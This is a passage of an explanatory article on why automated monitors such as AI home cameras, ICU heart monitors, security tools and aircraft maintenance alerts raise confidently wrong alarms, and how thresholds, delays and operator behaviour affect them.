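# How people detect and correct confidently wrong reports from automated monitoring systems

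## What is a confidently wrong monitoring report, and why would anyone produce one on purpose?

A monitoring system is a machine that continuously checks sensor readings or records and reports when something seems wrong. Hospitals use such systems to watch heart rhythms, and airlines use them to watch engines. All of them make mistakes. A report is confidently wrong when it states without qualification that something has happened when it hasn't. The person who receives it can believe it, ignore it or check it, often while busy with something else. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have run experiments on that choice for decades.

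Home-security cameras provide everyday examples. Kristi Buckley, a federal contractor in Houston, was at work when her Wyze camera, which looks out of her living-room window, sent her phone an alert that the neighbor's house was on fire. She played the video and saw that the supposed flames were the red brake lights of the neighbor's car. *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a Wall Street Journal story by Scott Calvert published in Hindustan Times, also describes a tornado warning set off by a funnel-shaped reflection in Buckley's window, though Calvert does not say how she ruled it out. A Ring camera on Long Island identified a raccoon as a bear, and a Blink camera in Florida identified a woman sweeping her porch in brown leisurewear as one.

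Buckley still loves her camera because it can identify a blue jay. Wyze told Calvert that its descriptions are usually accurate, and Ring conceded that its own may occasionally be imprecise. Calvert gives no error rate for either company, so his cases are good evidence of what kinds of mistakes occur but don't show how often.

### From the sensor to the decision

In a proposed rule for cockpit alerts, the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2009), divided the machine's work into condition sensing, information processing and alert presentation. A person then decides what to do. An error can occur at any of these four steps.

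The sensor may capture a bad picture before any software processes it. Vanessa Soderstrom, the woman with the broom, once received an alert that a person was jumping from the roof of a house. She had only stood up quickly on her screened porch, and she suspected the screen had warped the camera's view.

Processing comes next. A simple system compares a number with a threshold, the strength of evidence at which it raises an alarm. AI cameras add a second step. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle must first trigger a recorded event, and only then does the software write a description of it. The owner may see the results of the two steps separately, as in Google's example of a "Person seen" notification that later changes to "Person rides bike outside." The detector can therefore be right that something moved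 while the description is wrong about what it was.

A failure at the first step also leaves the second with nothing to describe. Sharma (2026) reported in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* that Google added sounds such as breaking glass and footsteps to its descriptions in November 2026. But the camera captures and describes a sound only after one of the triggers listed above. If a window breaks out of view and nothing moves in front of the lens, the owner should expect no description.

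The way a report is presented determines what information the recipient has for judging it. BGR's *Your Ring Camera Has An AI Description Feature (And It's Pretty Creepy)* describes a Ring notification as a sentence with a short animated preview, so the owner can compare the two. Cockpit alerts, by contrast, are meant to interrupt whatever the crew is doing. The US rule, as FAA (2022) states it, requires warnings and cautions to reach the crew through at least two senses. This makes true warnings hard to overlook, but it also makes it hard for the crew to keep working during a false one.

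A person who receives an alarm can act on it, ignore it or look for more evidence first. Sometimes the operator has no other data to consult, and Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, give remote smoke detectors and in-flight icing alerts as examples. When other data do exist, checking them takes time away from other work.

### Four outcomes, and three kinds of unwanted alarm

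An event either occurs or does not, and the system either raises an alarm or stays silent. That gives four outcomes, illustrated here with a house fire.

| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit: the owner hears of a real fire | False alarm: the owner hears of a fire that is really brake lights |
| **Silence** | Miss: the house burns and no alert comes | Correct silence: nothing burns and no alert comes |

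Engineers usually read this table by column. The hit rate is the share of real events that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that do. The person with the phone sees only the rows. Buckley can learn from experience how often a fire alert has meant a fire. This is the positive predictive value, or hits divided by all alarms, true and false. The matching figure for the lower row, the negative predictive value, is the share of silences that are correct. Manzey and colleagues expect operators to form a rough picture of these two values, not of the hit and false-alarm rates. The distinction matters because the positive predictive value also falls as the event becomes rarer, so an accurate detector of rare events can still be wrong most of the times it sounds.

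Some unwanted alarms are nuisance alarms rather than false alarms as the table defines them. A nuisance alarm is correct by the system's settings but calls for no action, such as an alert that a person is on the porch when the person is the owner taking out the rubbish. The FAA rule treats the two problems separately. Designers must prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts, and they must also give the crew a way to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert when a failure of the alerting function has caused it and it interferes with safe flying. People use the terms more loosely for consumer products. Sharma writes that Google improved its Activity Zones, the parts of the picture an owner marks as of interest, to reduce "false alerts", though an alert about a real passer-by on the pavement is strictly a nuisance alarm.

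A fabricated anomaly is an event or object that a person or a generative model (software that composes new text or images from patterns in its training data) describes without any evidence in the underlying data. The software reported Buckley's fire because it misread a red glow in the picture, so that fire was not fabricated. A closer candidate is among the complaints Android Authority collected about Home Brief, Google's evening summary of a household's camera events. One user disputed a summary, saying nobody had been home for the entire 24 hours. That summary may also have been a misreading, since another user's indoor cameras mistook a passing car's lights for a person moving in the room.

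The difference can affect how long it takes to check a report. Someone who replays a misread clip finds the brake lights, which explain the mistake, and can stop. A fabricated anomaly has no source in the data, so a careful person may search for some time before concluding that there is nothing to find.

### Why the report shows no doubt

A threshold discards information. Suppose a smoke detector computes a score from 0 to 100 and sounds at 60 or above. Scores of 61 and 99 produce the same tone, so the person who hears it can't tell whether the score barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it.

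Written descriptions lose the doubt in a different way. A generative model can write a fluent declarative sentence whether the evidence in the picture is strong or weak, and the sentence shows no uncertainty unless the designers arrange for a qualifier or a number. Readers therefore can't judge the evidence by how fluent the sentence is. In Calvert's story, William Dickey of Maine tested his Blink camera by wearing horror-movie masks. When he looked into it as Pennywise the clown, the alert read "A person is standing on the porch and looking around", which was true, but its tone was no more or less assured than that of the reports of bears.

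The word "confidently" describes how a report reads to its recipient, whether or not the system computed a high probability. Buckley couldn't tell from her phone whether the software had rated fire much likelier than brake lights or only slightly likelier.

Detail makes a wrong alert more convincing. One user quoted by Android Authority complained of inaccurate descriptions that specified a white Tesla Model 3 and an arrival just after 5:05 PM. Details like these suggest that somebody looked closely. The older kind of alert only reports motion, so the owner has to open the video to learn anything more. Google presents its AI notifications as a way to see what happened at a glance, so an owner can read the text and skip the video.

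Some recipients doubt an alert's description but still take the alert seriously. Tauf Chowdhury, the Ring customer with the raccoon, doubted from the start that there was a bear on his property, but he worried that the camera had picked up a person of similar proportions and wanted to know what was out there.

### Errors made on purpose

All the errors so far were accidents, but people also produce false reports deliberately. In research on this subject, experimenters have done this the longest. They have little choice, because the effect of false reports is hard to isolate in real workplaces. A researcher might want to know whether nurses respond more slowly when half of their alarms are false, but a ward with many false alarms may also have sicker patients, older equipment or fewer staff, any of which could slow a nurse down. For many alarms, nobody establishes whether something was wrong,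 so the researcher cannot compute the share that were false. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides, and therefore knows, which alarms are false, and can give groups different error rates while keeping the task the same.

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments of this sort with 256 participants in all. Participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm system while working on one or two other tasks. The researchers set the share of true alarms at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent by changing how often faults occurred, so the share of correct silences also varied, between 98 and 41 per cent. A difference between two of these groups could in principle come from either change.

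In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler varied the accuracy of one cue at a time. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine numbers, each shown for two seconds, as a stand-in for airport luggage screening. In half of the blocks, a red cue ("threat") or a green cue ("no threat") appeared before each image. For two groups, the red cue was right 90 per cent of the time and the green cue either 75 or 95 per cent. For the other two, the green cue was right 90 per cent of the time and the red cue either 75 or 95 per cent. The experiment was tidy but somewhat unrealistic, because half of all the images contained the target and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right. Few people who watch real monitors work under either condition.

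Trainers and auditors also produce false reports on purpose. They slip planted errors, false items whose true answers they have on file, into ordinary work to teach the people who check it, to measure how many errors they catch, or to keep them alert, though whether planted errors do keep people alert is an empirical question. Dickey's masks were a home-made audit too, but he was testing the machine, not the person who reads its reports.

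An attacker wants the operator to make a mistake, such as shutting down a healthy pump or losing trust in the alarms shortly before a real break-in. The attacker might stage a scene in front of the sensor, alter the data before it reaches the software, or forge the alert itself.

All of these may look the same on the operator's screen. They differ in who knows the truth and what that person means to do with it. Experimenters and auditors know which reports are false and can say so afterwards; Wiczorek and colleagues, for example, debriefed their students at the end of the session. An attacker also knows, but has reason to keep quiet. After an accident, nobody knows which reports are false until somebody checks.

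### Two ways to respond, and two ways to fail

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alarm, as Buckley would if she called the fire brigade because of an alert. Reliance means taking no precaution while the system is silent, as she would if she never looked at the neighbor's house because her phone was quiet. In Meyer's analysis, a rational operator's compliance depends only on how often alarms are true, and reliance only on how often silences are correct.

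Wiczorek and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether people behave that way. They first measured each student's own threshold for answering "threat", using the formula

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where both rates describe the student's answers and z converts a proportion into units of the standard normal distribution. A lower c means a greater readiness to answer "threat". Compliance is then c without any cue minus c after a red cue, and reliance is c after a green cue minus c without any cue. Take an invented student who, with no cue, answers "threat" to 70 per cent of the images that contain the target and to 30 per cent of those that do not. That student's c is 0. If the two figures rise to 90 and 60 per cent after a red cue, c drops to about −0.77, and compliance is 0.77.

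The accuracy of the green cue had no detectable effect on compliance, as Meyer's analysis predicts. Reliance did not follow the prediction, because false alarms made the students distrust the green cue as well. When a quarter of the red cues were false, the students gave the green cue no weight, although it was right 90 per cent of the time. With about 15 students in each group, the lack of a detectable effect on compliance is weaker evidence than the result for reliance.

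Three more terms describe how these responses go wrong:

- Automation bias is following a machine's output in place of seeking or weighing other evidence. It can produce a commission error, which is acting on a wrong report, or an omission error, which is failing to act because the machine reported nothing.
- Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both problems, links it to situations in which other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and concludes that it overlaps with automation bias.
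- Alarm fatigue is the dulled response of workers exposed to very many alarms, most of which need no action.

People can err by believing a false report or by ignoring a true one. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on a machine "misuse" and neglect of a useful one "disuse," and they named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Buckley could call the fire brigade over brake lights. But after repeated false fire alerts, she could also ignore a real fire at the neighbor's house, since that alert may well use the same words. Advice to be more skeptical would make her less likely to believe a false alert but more likely to ignore a true one, so any remedy has to account for the true reports it leads people to reject.

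That loss is easy to underrate, because a person who double-checks a machine looks prudent. The students in the luggage task could see the image as well as the cue, yet they did worse than if they had followed the cue every time. Wiczorek and colleagues scored them on d′, a measure of how well someone tells targets from non-targets, on which guessing scores 0. In the groups with the more accurate cues, the students averaged 2.05 in the first block with cues and 2.39 in the second. Always following the cue would have scored 3.03.

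## Why do accurate detectors raise so many false alarms, and how can the number be cut?

Suppose a detector checks a million cases, of which 100 contain a real event. It catches 99 per cent of the events and raises a false alarm in only 1 per cent of the other cases. That gives 99 true alarms, but 1 per cent of the 999,900 cases without an event is 9,999 false alarms. The operator receives 10,098 alarms, of which about 1 per cent are true.

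The general formula for the positive predictive value (PPV) is

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

where p is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The numerator is the share of all cases that produce a true alarm, and the denominator is the share that produce any alarm. The arithmetic is easier to follow as a ratio:

true alarms / false alarms = p/(1 − p) × H/F

In the example, p/(1 − p) is 1/9,999 and H/F is 99, which gives one true alarm for every 101 false ones. With events this rare, improving this ratio depends almost entirely on lowering the false-alarm rate, F. Even a perfect hit rate would leave about 100 false alarms for every true one. For half the alarms to be true, H/F would have to reach 9,999, and since H can't exceed 1, F would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent.

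The obvious way to lower F is to raise the threshold. Suppose that at the higher threshold, the detector catches 90 per cent of events and raises a false alarm in 0.01 per cent of cases with no event.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Events caught | 99 | 90 |
| Events missed | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 1% | 47% |

The higher setting misses nine more events but raises about 9,900 fewer false alarms. A real detector may avoid fewer false alarms for the same number of extra missed events. This would happen to the detector in the left-hand column if its scores for events and non-events followed two normal curves of equal width. With its threshold set high enough to catch only 90 per cent of events, it would still raise about 375 false alarms, and 19 per cent of its alarms would be true. Engineers have to measure this trade-off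 for each detector.

### Where the best threshold lies

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling real signals from noise, has a rule for choosing. Let L be the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the event has occurred than if it hasn't. Let C(miss) be the extra cost of staying silent during a real event, and C(false) the extra cost of sounding an alarm when nothing has happened. An alarm is the cheaper choice on average when the probability of an event, given the evidence, times C(miss) exceeds the probability of no event times C(false). Bayes' rule turns that condition into

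L > (1 − p)/p × C(false)/C(miss)

and the right-hand side is the best threshold. Rare events push it up and costly misses pull it down. With one event in 10,000 cases and equal costs, the evidence would have to be 9,999 times likelier under an event before an alarm was worthwhile. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, a ratio of about 10 is enough. At that point the chance that anything is wrong is still only about 0.1 per cent, and sounding the alarm is nonetheless the right decision.

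The two settings in the table can be compared in the same way. The lower threshold is better if missing one cardiac arrest is worse than raising about 1,100 false alarms. If a nurse needs two minutes to check an alarm, 1,100 checks take about 37 hours. Many hospitals would accept that much extra nursing work to catch one more cardiac arrest, so a monitor may be set well even if 99 per cent of its alarms are false.

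The weak point in this reasoning is that the formula treats every false alarm as equally harmful. Because of alarm fatigue, each additional false alarm also makes the true ones less useful. A designer who tests a detector on recordings, with no nurse in the room, won't see this effect.

The formula also leaves out who bears the burden of false alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, observe that makers of network-security tools compete on how many attacks they detect, while the customer's staff do the checking. Analysts who work for an outside client have similar motives. One engineer told the researchers that most analysts are afraid not to pass an alarm on, and another interviewee mentioned fines. Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025), in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, write that alarm systems across industries produce excessive false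 alarms because their designers want to avoid misses. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers of patient monitors deliberately choose settings with a high false-alarm rate.

### What a hospital counted

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored every alarm from the bedside monitors of five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 audible alarms a day per bed, or about one every eight minutes.

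Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six types that the hospital considered important enough to be audible. For each alarm, they could consult seven leads, which are views of the heart's electrical signal from different electrodes, as well as traces of blood pressure and oxygen and the patient's record. Two of them rated the same sample of 300 alarms and agreed 95 per cent of the time. The nurses judged 11,251 of the alarms, or 88.8 per cent, to be false. Drew and colleagues call this a false positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false, so it can't be compared with the 1 per cent in the worked example.

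The monitors rarely made an error on any given heartbeat. They ran for 48,173 hours on these patients, or about 231 million heartbeats at an assumed 80 beats a minute, and raised one of these false alarms for roughly every 20,000 beats. Nine in ten alarms were still false because dangerous rhythms are even rarer than these errors.

A single patient supplied 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, or 45 per cent. This patient's heartbeat barely registered in six of the seven leads, so the software repeatedly raised alarms for a paused or slow heart. The overall false-alarm rate of 88.8 per cent therefore describes the month's alarms as a whole better than those at a typical bed. The rate also differed widely between types of alarm. It was 32 per cent for ventricular fibrillation but 97 per cent for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm that starts in the lower chambers. The overall rate covers only the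 six types that the nurses checked, while the monitors produced two and a half million alarms of all kinds.

True alarms were often of little use too. The nurses confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that also starts in the lower chambers, not counting those from one patient whose implanted device quickly ended every episode. Only 12 of the 168 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which treatment guidelines call for action.

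Counts from other hospitals vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, recorded 426 alarms during 40 hours in a Brazilian coronary unit, or about 11 an hour for the whole unit. Nearly half came from infusion pumps, ventilators and other equipment that the San Francisco researchers did not study. An earlier American database recorded 48 alarms per bed per day. Drew and colleagues suspect that this figure was lower because the database included only patients with a pressure line in an artery, who are usually sedated and move less. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites earlier research in which counts ranged from 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day and the share that were false ranged from 86 to 99.5 per cent.

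### What security analysts mean by "99% false"

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computer networks for attacks. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 people from seven of them. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently report events that never happened. The figure in the paper's title is an estimate one lead analyst gave in conversation: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." One survey respondent said that one alert in 100 was an actual threat, while another said that 50 in 200 were legitimate.

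The interviews also showed that analysts use "false positive" for both false alarms and nuisance alarms. They call the nuisance alarms benign triggers, because the organisation has a legitimate reason for whatever set them off, and interviewees thought these were more common than false alarms. One centre received many alarms about outdated versions of Java that customers did have installed and kept anyway. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that benign triggers made up most of the 99 per cent, though nobody in the study counted them.

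Some alarms are hard to classify as true or false. One customer sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding table, and each sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack in which someone smuggles database commands into a web form. "Drop table" is such a command. The alarm was correct if it meant only that these words had appeared, but false if it meant that someone was attacking the database, which is how most recipients would read it. Failed attacks are also hard to classify, because the attacker is real but the defenders may have nothing left to do. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues put failed attacks in a separate category. They set out to measure alerts at a working security centre because earlier researchers had relied on user studies.

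This confusion of terms may explain a contradiction in the literature. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. An analyst who thinks of the Java alarms as correct could sincerely say this and still have too many alarms to handle. A more accurate detector would not reduce these alarms, because it would find the outdated Java just as often. Knowledge of the organisation would help. At one centre, analysts spent time on a surge of strange network traffic that came from a new security tool somebody had installed without telling them.

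Analysts still complain about false alarms despite newer tools. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, write that benign alerts overwhelm analysts, and that the problem is worse for outside providers because they switch between clients and see little of each client's business. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) describe centres where analysts have state-of-the-art software and current threat feeds but still face too many false alarms.

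### Deadbands and delays

Many unwanted alarms come from a reading that hovers near its limit. If a tank has a high-level alarm at 80 per cent and ripples produce readings of 79.6, 80.2, 79.7, 80.3, 79.8 and 80.1, the alarm sounds three times, though the level has hardly changed. Engineers call this chattering. A deadband, which is a gap between the value at which an alarm starts and the value at which it clears, can prevent it. If the tank's alarm starts at 80 and clears only below 78, the same six readings produce one alarm. But the level could then sink to 78.5 and climb dangerously without a second alarm, because the first never cleared.

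A time delay holds the alarm back until the reading has stayed beyond its limit for a set period. If random noise pushes 1 per cent of readings over the limit, and the system requires three such readings in a row, the chance that noise alone produces them is one in a million. In practice, disturbances are seldom so random. A patient brushing their teeth can disturb the heart trace until they finish, and a delay of three readings won't prevent the false alarm. To choose a delay, an engineer needs to know how long unwanted alarms last and how long real ones can safely be delayed.

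Drew and colleagues had those durations for 6,196 ST-segment alarms in a 16-bed cardiac unit. The ST segment is a part of the heart trace that shifts when the heart muscle is short of blood, but it can also shift briefly when the patient changes position. A 30-second delay would have removed 4,981 of the alarms, or 80 per cent. A one-minute delay would have removed 91 per cent and cut the unit's load from 200 a day to about 17. The diagnostic criterion requires a change that lasts at least a minute, so the longer delay should remove no alarm that meets it, though every remaining alarm would come a minute later.

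Ventricular tachycardia allows less delay. Of the 168 confirmed episodes, 25 lasted ten seconds or more, so a ten-second delay would have removed 85 per cent of these true but mostly brief alarms. A 30-second delay would have removed more and matches the treatment guideline, but all 12 episodes that lasted that long were life-threatening, and staff would have lost half a minute in each. Drew and colleagues reject the 30-second delay as too extreme and favour ten seconds.

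All these reductions were calculated from stored recordings. So was an estimate by Welch, quoted by Drew and colleagues, that lengthening a delay from 5 to 15 seconds could remove 70 per cent of alarms. Drew and colleagues point out that Welch had no data on what happened to patients. When they published, they were completing a randomised trial that combined a 20-second delay for blood-oxygen alarms with an alarm limit of 88 instead of 90 per cent saturation. Because the trial changed both settings at once, it could show whether the combination was safe, but not which change was responsible for any benefit.

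Control engineers can tune delays and deadbands together. Herdt and colleagues describe a method of plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each combination and choosing one from the resulting curve. The method requires recordings of real faults, because the hit rate can't be calculated without them.

### Requiring a second signal

Raising the threshold in the worked example made the system miss nine more events. The engineer could instead keep the lower threshold and add a second detector of the same quality, with an alarm only when both agree. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly report an event in 1 per cent of 1 per cent of the quiet cases, which again gives about 100 false alarms. Both will catch an event 98 per cent of the time. About half the alarms are then true, and the system misses two events instead of the ten it missed with the higher threshold.

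Checking one signal against another helps only if the same disturbance doesn't affect both. In one recording from San Francisco, movement, probably from toothbrushing, produced what looked like a deadly heart rhythm in six of seven ECG leads. It also disturbed the breathing sensor, which gave a rate of 162 breaths a minute. Software that treated fast breathing as confirmation of a crisis would have wrongly raised its confidence that the rhythm was real. The seventh lead and the arterial pressure trace both showed a normal heartbeat.

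The monitors' software made poor use of the available leads. A heartbeat was visible in at least one lead in 91 per cent of false reports that the heart had stopped and 94 per cent of false reports of a pause. The patient with 5,725 alarms had a usable signal in the chest lead throughout. Drew and colleagues recommend that the software search all the leads for a clean signal. They also found that poor signal quality accounted for only 9 per cent of the false alarms, which limits the number that fresh electrodes could prevent.

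Making the software more sensitive to weak heartbeats can cause it to miss a cardiac arrest. When the lower chambers of the heart stop, the upper ones may continue to produce small waves. If the software counts those waves as heartbeats, it will not sound an alarm, even though the patient's circulation is failing. Under the American standard for heart monitors, monitors should ignore waves below 0.15 millivolts to reduce this risk. Manufacturers often choose a higher cut-off, such as 0.5 millivolts, but their monitors then miss genuine weak beats and can falsely report a cardiac arrest.

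Network defenders can cut false alarms by combining many weak signals. Roelofs (2024) tested a model that pools the output of several detectors in a company with more than 50,000 employees. It found all 592 attacks in the evaluation with two false positives, a positive predictive value above 99 per cent. This shows that a high false-alarm count isn't inevitable where the signals are rich enough, although such an evaluation can only count attacks that somebody had already recognised. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) addresses the earlier stage of writing detection rules. It takes up a criticism by Vermeer and colleagues that filters of this type are "end of pipe" solutions, which sort through a large volume of alerts after detectors have produced them. More specific rules would reduce the number of alerts produced, but an attacker who changes a detail could evade them.

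### Alarms that call for no action

In older control rooms, each alarm needed its own wiring and space on a panel board, so engineers who wanted a new one often had to give up an old one. Digital control systems removed that limit. Engineers could add an alarm by typing in a value, and some installers habitually set alarms at 20 and 80 per cent of every instrument's range. The remedy is to review what the operator is supposed to do about each alarm, and to remove those that require no action or record them only in a log.

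Hospital monitors have also accumulated such alarms. The most common in San Francisco was for premature ventricular contractions, or extra heartbeats, with 854,901 alarms recorded in the month. Doctors in the 1960s believed that these beats led to fatal rhythms and treated them with drugs. A trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. Twenty-five years later, the monitors still counted the beats, though the hospital had switched off the sound. Drew and colleagues would keep the alarm because extra beats can be an early sign of a lethal rhythm in patients on certain drugs. They propose combining the beats with a second measurement from the heart trace.

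After the study, the hospital also silenced its alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which needs no treatment under the guidelines and had not accompanied any resuscitation call. The researchers expected this to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, about 1 per cent of the 381,560. Not all clinicians agree with this choice. At another hospital, Whalen and colleagues raised the same alarm to the highest priority so that nurses would be sure to look at it.

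Adjusting limits to the individual patient could prevent more alarms. One patient in San Francisco had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and a rate of 130 to 135, and the high-rate alarm was set at 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour over a six-day stay. Drew and colleagues suggest that the monitor should detect the pattern and offer a higher limit, then offer the old limit again once treatment brings the rate down, since a forgotten adjustment would hide a relapse. Herdt and colleagues cite research from other settings in which giving operators control over alarm limits sometimes led to more missed events and added the work of resetting them. Industrial plants can automate some of the adjustments with state-based alarms, which use different limits for start-up and normal running, for example. These go wrong if the system misidentifies the state.

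Operators can temporarily suppress an alarm that is useless only for now. Control engineers call this shelving. If a technician takes a pump out of service, for example, the operator can shelve its low-flow alarm, which would otherwise sound all afternoon. The alarm stays on a visible list and returns automatically after a fixed period. The timer and the list matter because if somebody silences the alarm and forgets it, the system will miss the pump's next real failure. Drew and colleagues report that clinicians sometimes disable bothersome alarms permanently, and that the US Food and Drug Administration has warned of deaths from silenced monitors.

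Herdt and colleagues tried to suppress alarms automatically. They asked 24 engineering students to watch simulated plant readings for coming alarms while keeping a water tank at the right level. An eye tracker recorded where each student looked. If a student had looked at a reading at least twice shortly before its alarm, and the reading met a further condition such as being close to its limit, the system muted the sound and showed a plain outline. The students preferred this to ordinary alarms but did not control the tank any better. The method is also clearly risky because a person can look at a number without taking it in.

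### How many alarms are acceptable?

Two documents set the usual targets for industrial control rooms. Under EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, an average of fewer than one alarm every ten minutes per operator is very likely acceptable in steady running, and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable. The guide classes up to about ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. Under ISA-18.2, the standard of the International Society of Automation, about 150 alarms a day per operator is acceptable and about 300 is the most one operator can manage. The standard also recommends that no more than about 1 per cent of ten-minute periods contain over ten alarms. A nurse's post covering two of the San Francisco beds would receive around 374 audible alarms a day. As *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* points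 out, intensive care nurses often watch several patients at once, and they have to choose between simultaneous alarms.

The targets limit the number of alarms but don't measure whether they are true. If the million cases in the worked example were spread over a year, the detector would raise about 28 alarms a day and comfortably meet both targets, even though 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. A plant can also meet the targets by setting thresholds too high, and its monthly alarm report will look excellent until the detector misses a real event.

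Engineers have so far learned more from experiments in simulated control rooms about what operators prefer than about preventing accidents. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided 92 volunteers among four versions of a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, designed to include nuisance alarms and alarm floods. One version showed every alarm in white, and others coloured them by priority. Volunteers who had coloured alarms and paper instructions rated the instructions slightly higher than the other groups did. The researchers left the effect on performance to a later analysis, and colour-coding does not reduce the number of alarms.

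### Aircraft maintenance

Airlines now use monitoring systems that compare data from each flight with patterns that have preceded part failures, then advise the airline to inspect or replace a component. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Safran launches FleetLife predictive maintenance service for aircraft* describes a service from the French manufacturer Safran that its developers tried on more than 600,000 flights at ten airlines. Safran described operational benefits but published no figures for reduced delays or downtime. False alerts are a concern in the industry, and Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* describes how maintenance firms are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy against risk.

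In aircraft maintenance, a false alert may send a mechanic to remove a healthy part, while a miss often means a delayed flight, so the best threshold should usually be higher than for a cardiac monitor in intensive care. *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, by Sindewald, Latini and Rice, explains how Boeing handles a catalogue of thousands of alerts. Before building an alert, its engineers use costs to work out how well it must perform. They then test it on live data. After release, they allow a settling-in period during which they compare the number of alerts per flight with what they expected.

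Checking whether an alert was true takes a lot of work, because somebody has to match it with repair records that may be incomplete. Sindewald and colleagues recommend a simpler first step, which is to count how often airlines act on each alert and how often they reject it or let it expire. Engineers then calculate the positive predictive value and the hit rate only for the alerts that perform worst. These counts can mislead, as Sindewald and colleagues partly acknowledge. An airline may ignore a correct alert because it has no spare part in stock, and if mechanics always act on a false alert, it will appear to be accurate.

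Their main example is a valve that controls cooling air on the Boeing 737 MAX. A seal inside it tended to tear, and the resulting maintenance messages became a leading cause of disrupted schedules. Boeing's first alert used full recordings of each flight, which took a day or two to arrive and process but were still soon enough to be useful. A later version runs on the aircraft and gives the same warning in real time. The supplier then redesigned the valve, which made tears much rarer. Because the base rate fell on modified aircraft, an alert that was useful on the old valves would now be wrong far more often, even with the same software. Boeing is suppressing the alert for airlines that have reported making the modification. This depends on the airlines' records being accurate, since an old valve listed as new could tear without warning. Airlines have asked for an alert for the new valve,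 but how it fails is less clear, and Boeing's engineers are waiting for measurements of the current in the valve's motor before they build one.

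## What do operators do when most alarms are false?

People who have heard several false alarms tend to respond to the next one more slowly, or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described early experiments on it in *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). He warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled the shock, and later warned them again. Signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. But people can still respond to an alarm without feeling afraid, as when a nurse calmly goes to check the patient.

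In an experiment published in 1995, James Bliss and his colleagues had students work on a demanding computer task while alarms went off. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, so if half were true, they answered about half. This is called probability matching. The other students answered nearly every alarm or almost none.

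Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, summarise a later experiment, which appears to be one by Bliss and Dunn (2000). The main task became harder in three steps, and three groups received alarms at a low, medium or high rate. Responses to the alarms got worse as the main task became harder or the alarms more frequent. Participants again adjusted their response rate to the system's reliability, but some answered every alarm and one answered none. Those who chose to answer all or none said this left them the most attention for the main task.

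### Why matching costs more than a fixed rule

Suppose 100 alarms sound and 25 are true. The operator can't tell which, and has to decide whether to respond to each. Each needless response counts as one unit of loss. The table shows the total loss under three policies, both when ignoring a true alarm also counts as one unit and when it counts as ten.

| | Ignored true alarm costs 1 | Ignored true alarm costs 10 |
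|---|---|---|
| Respond to all 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Respond to none | 25 | 250 |
| Respond to 25 at random (matching) | 37.5 | 206.25 |

An operator who matches responds, on average, to 6.25 true alarms and 18.75 false ones, and ignores 18.75 true ones. Matching is never the best policy in the table. If missing a true alarm and responding to a false one are equally bad, the operator should ignore every alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the operator should answer every alarm.

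This holds for any constant costs. If q is the share of alarms that are true, r the share the operator answers, R the cost of a needless response and M the cost of ignoring a true alarm, the average cost per alarm is

r(1 − q)R + (1 − r)qM

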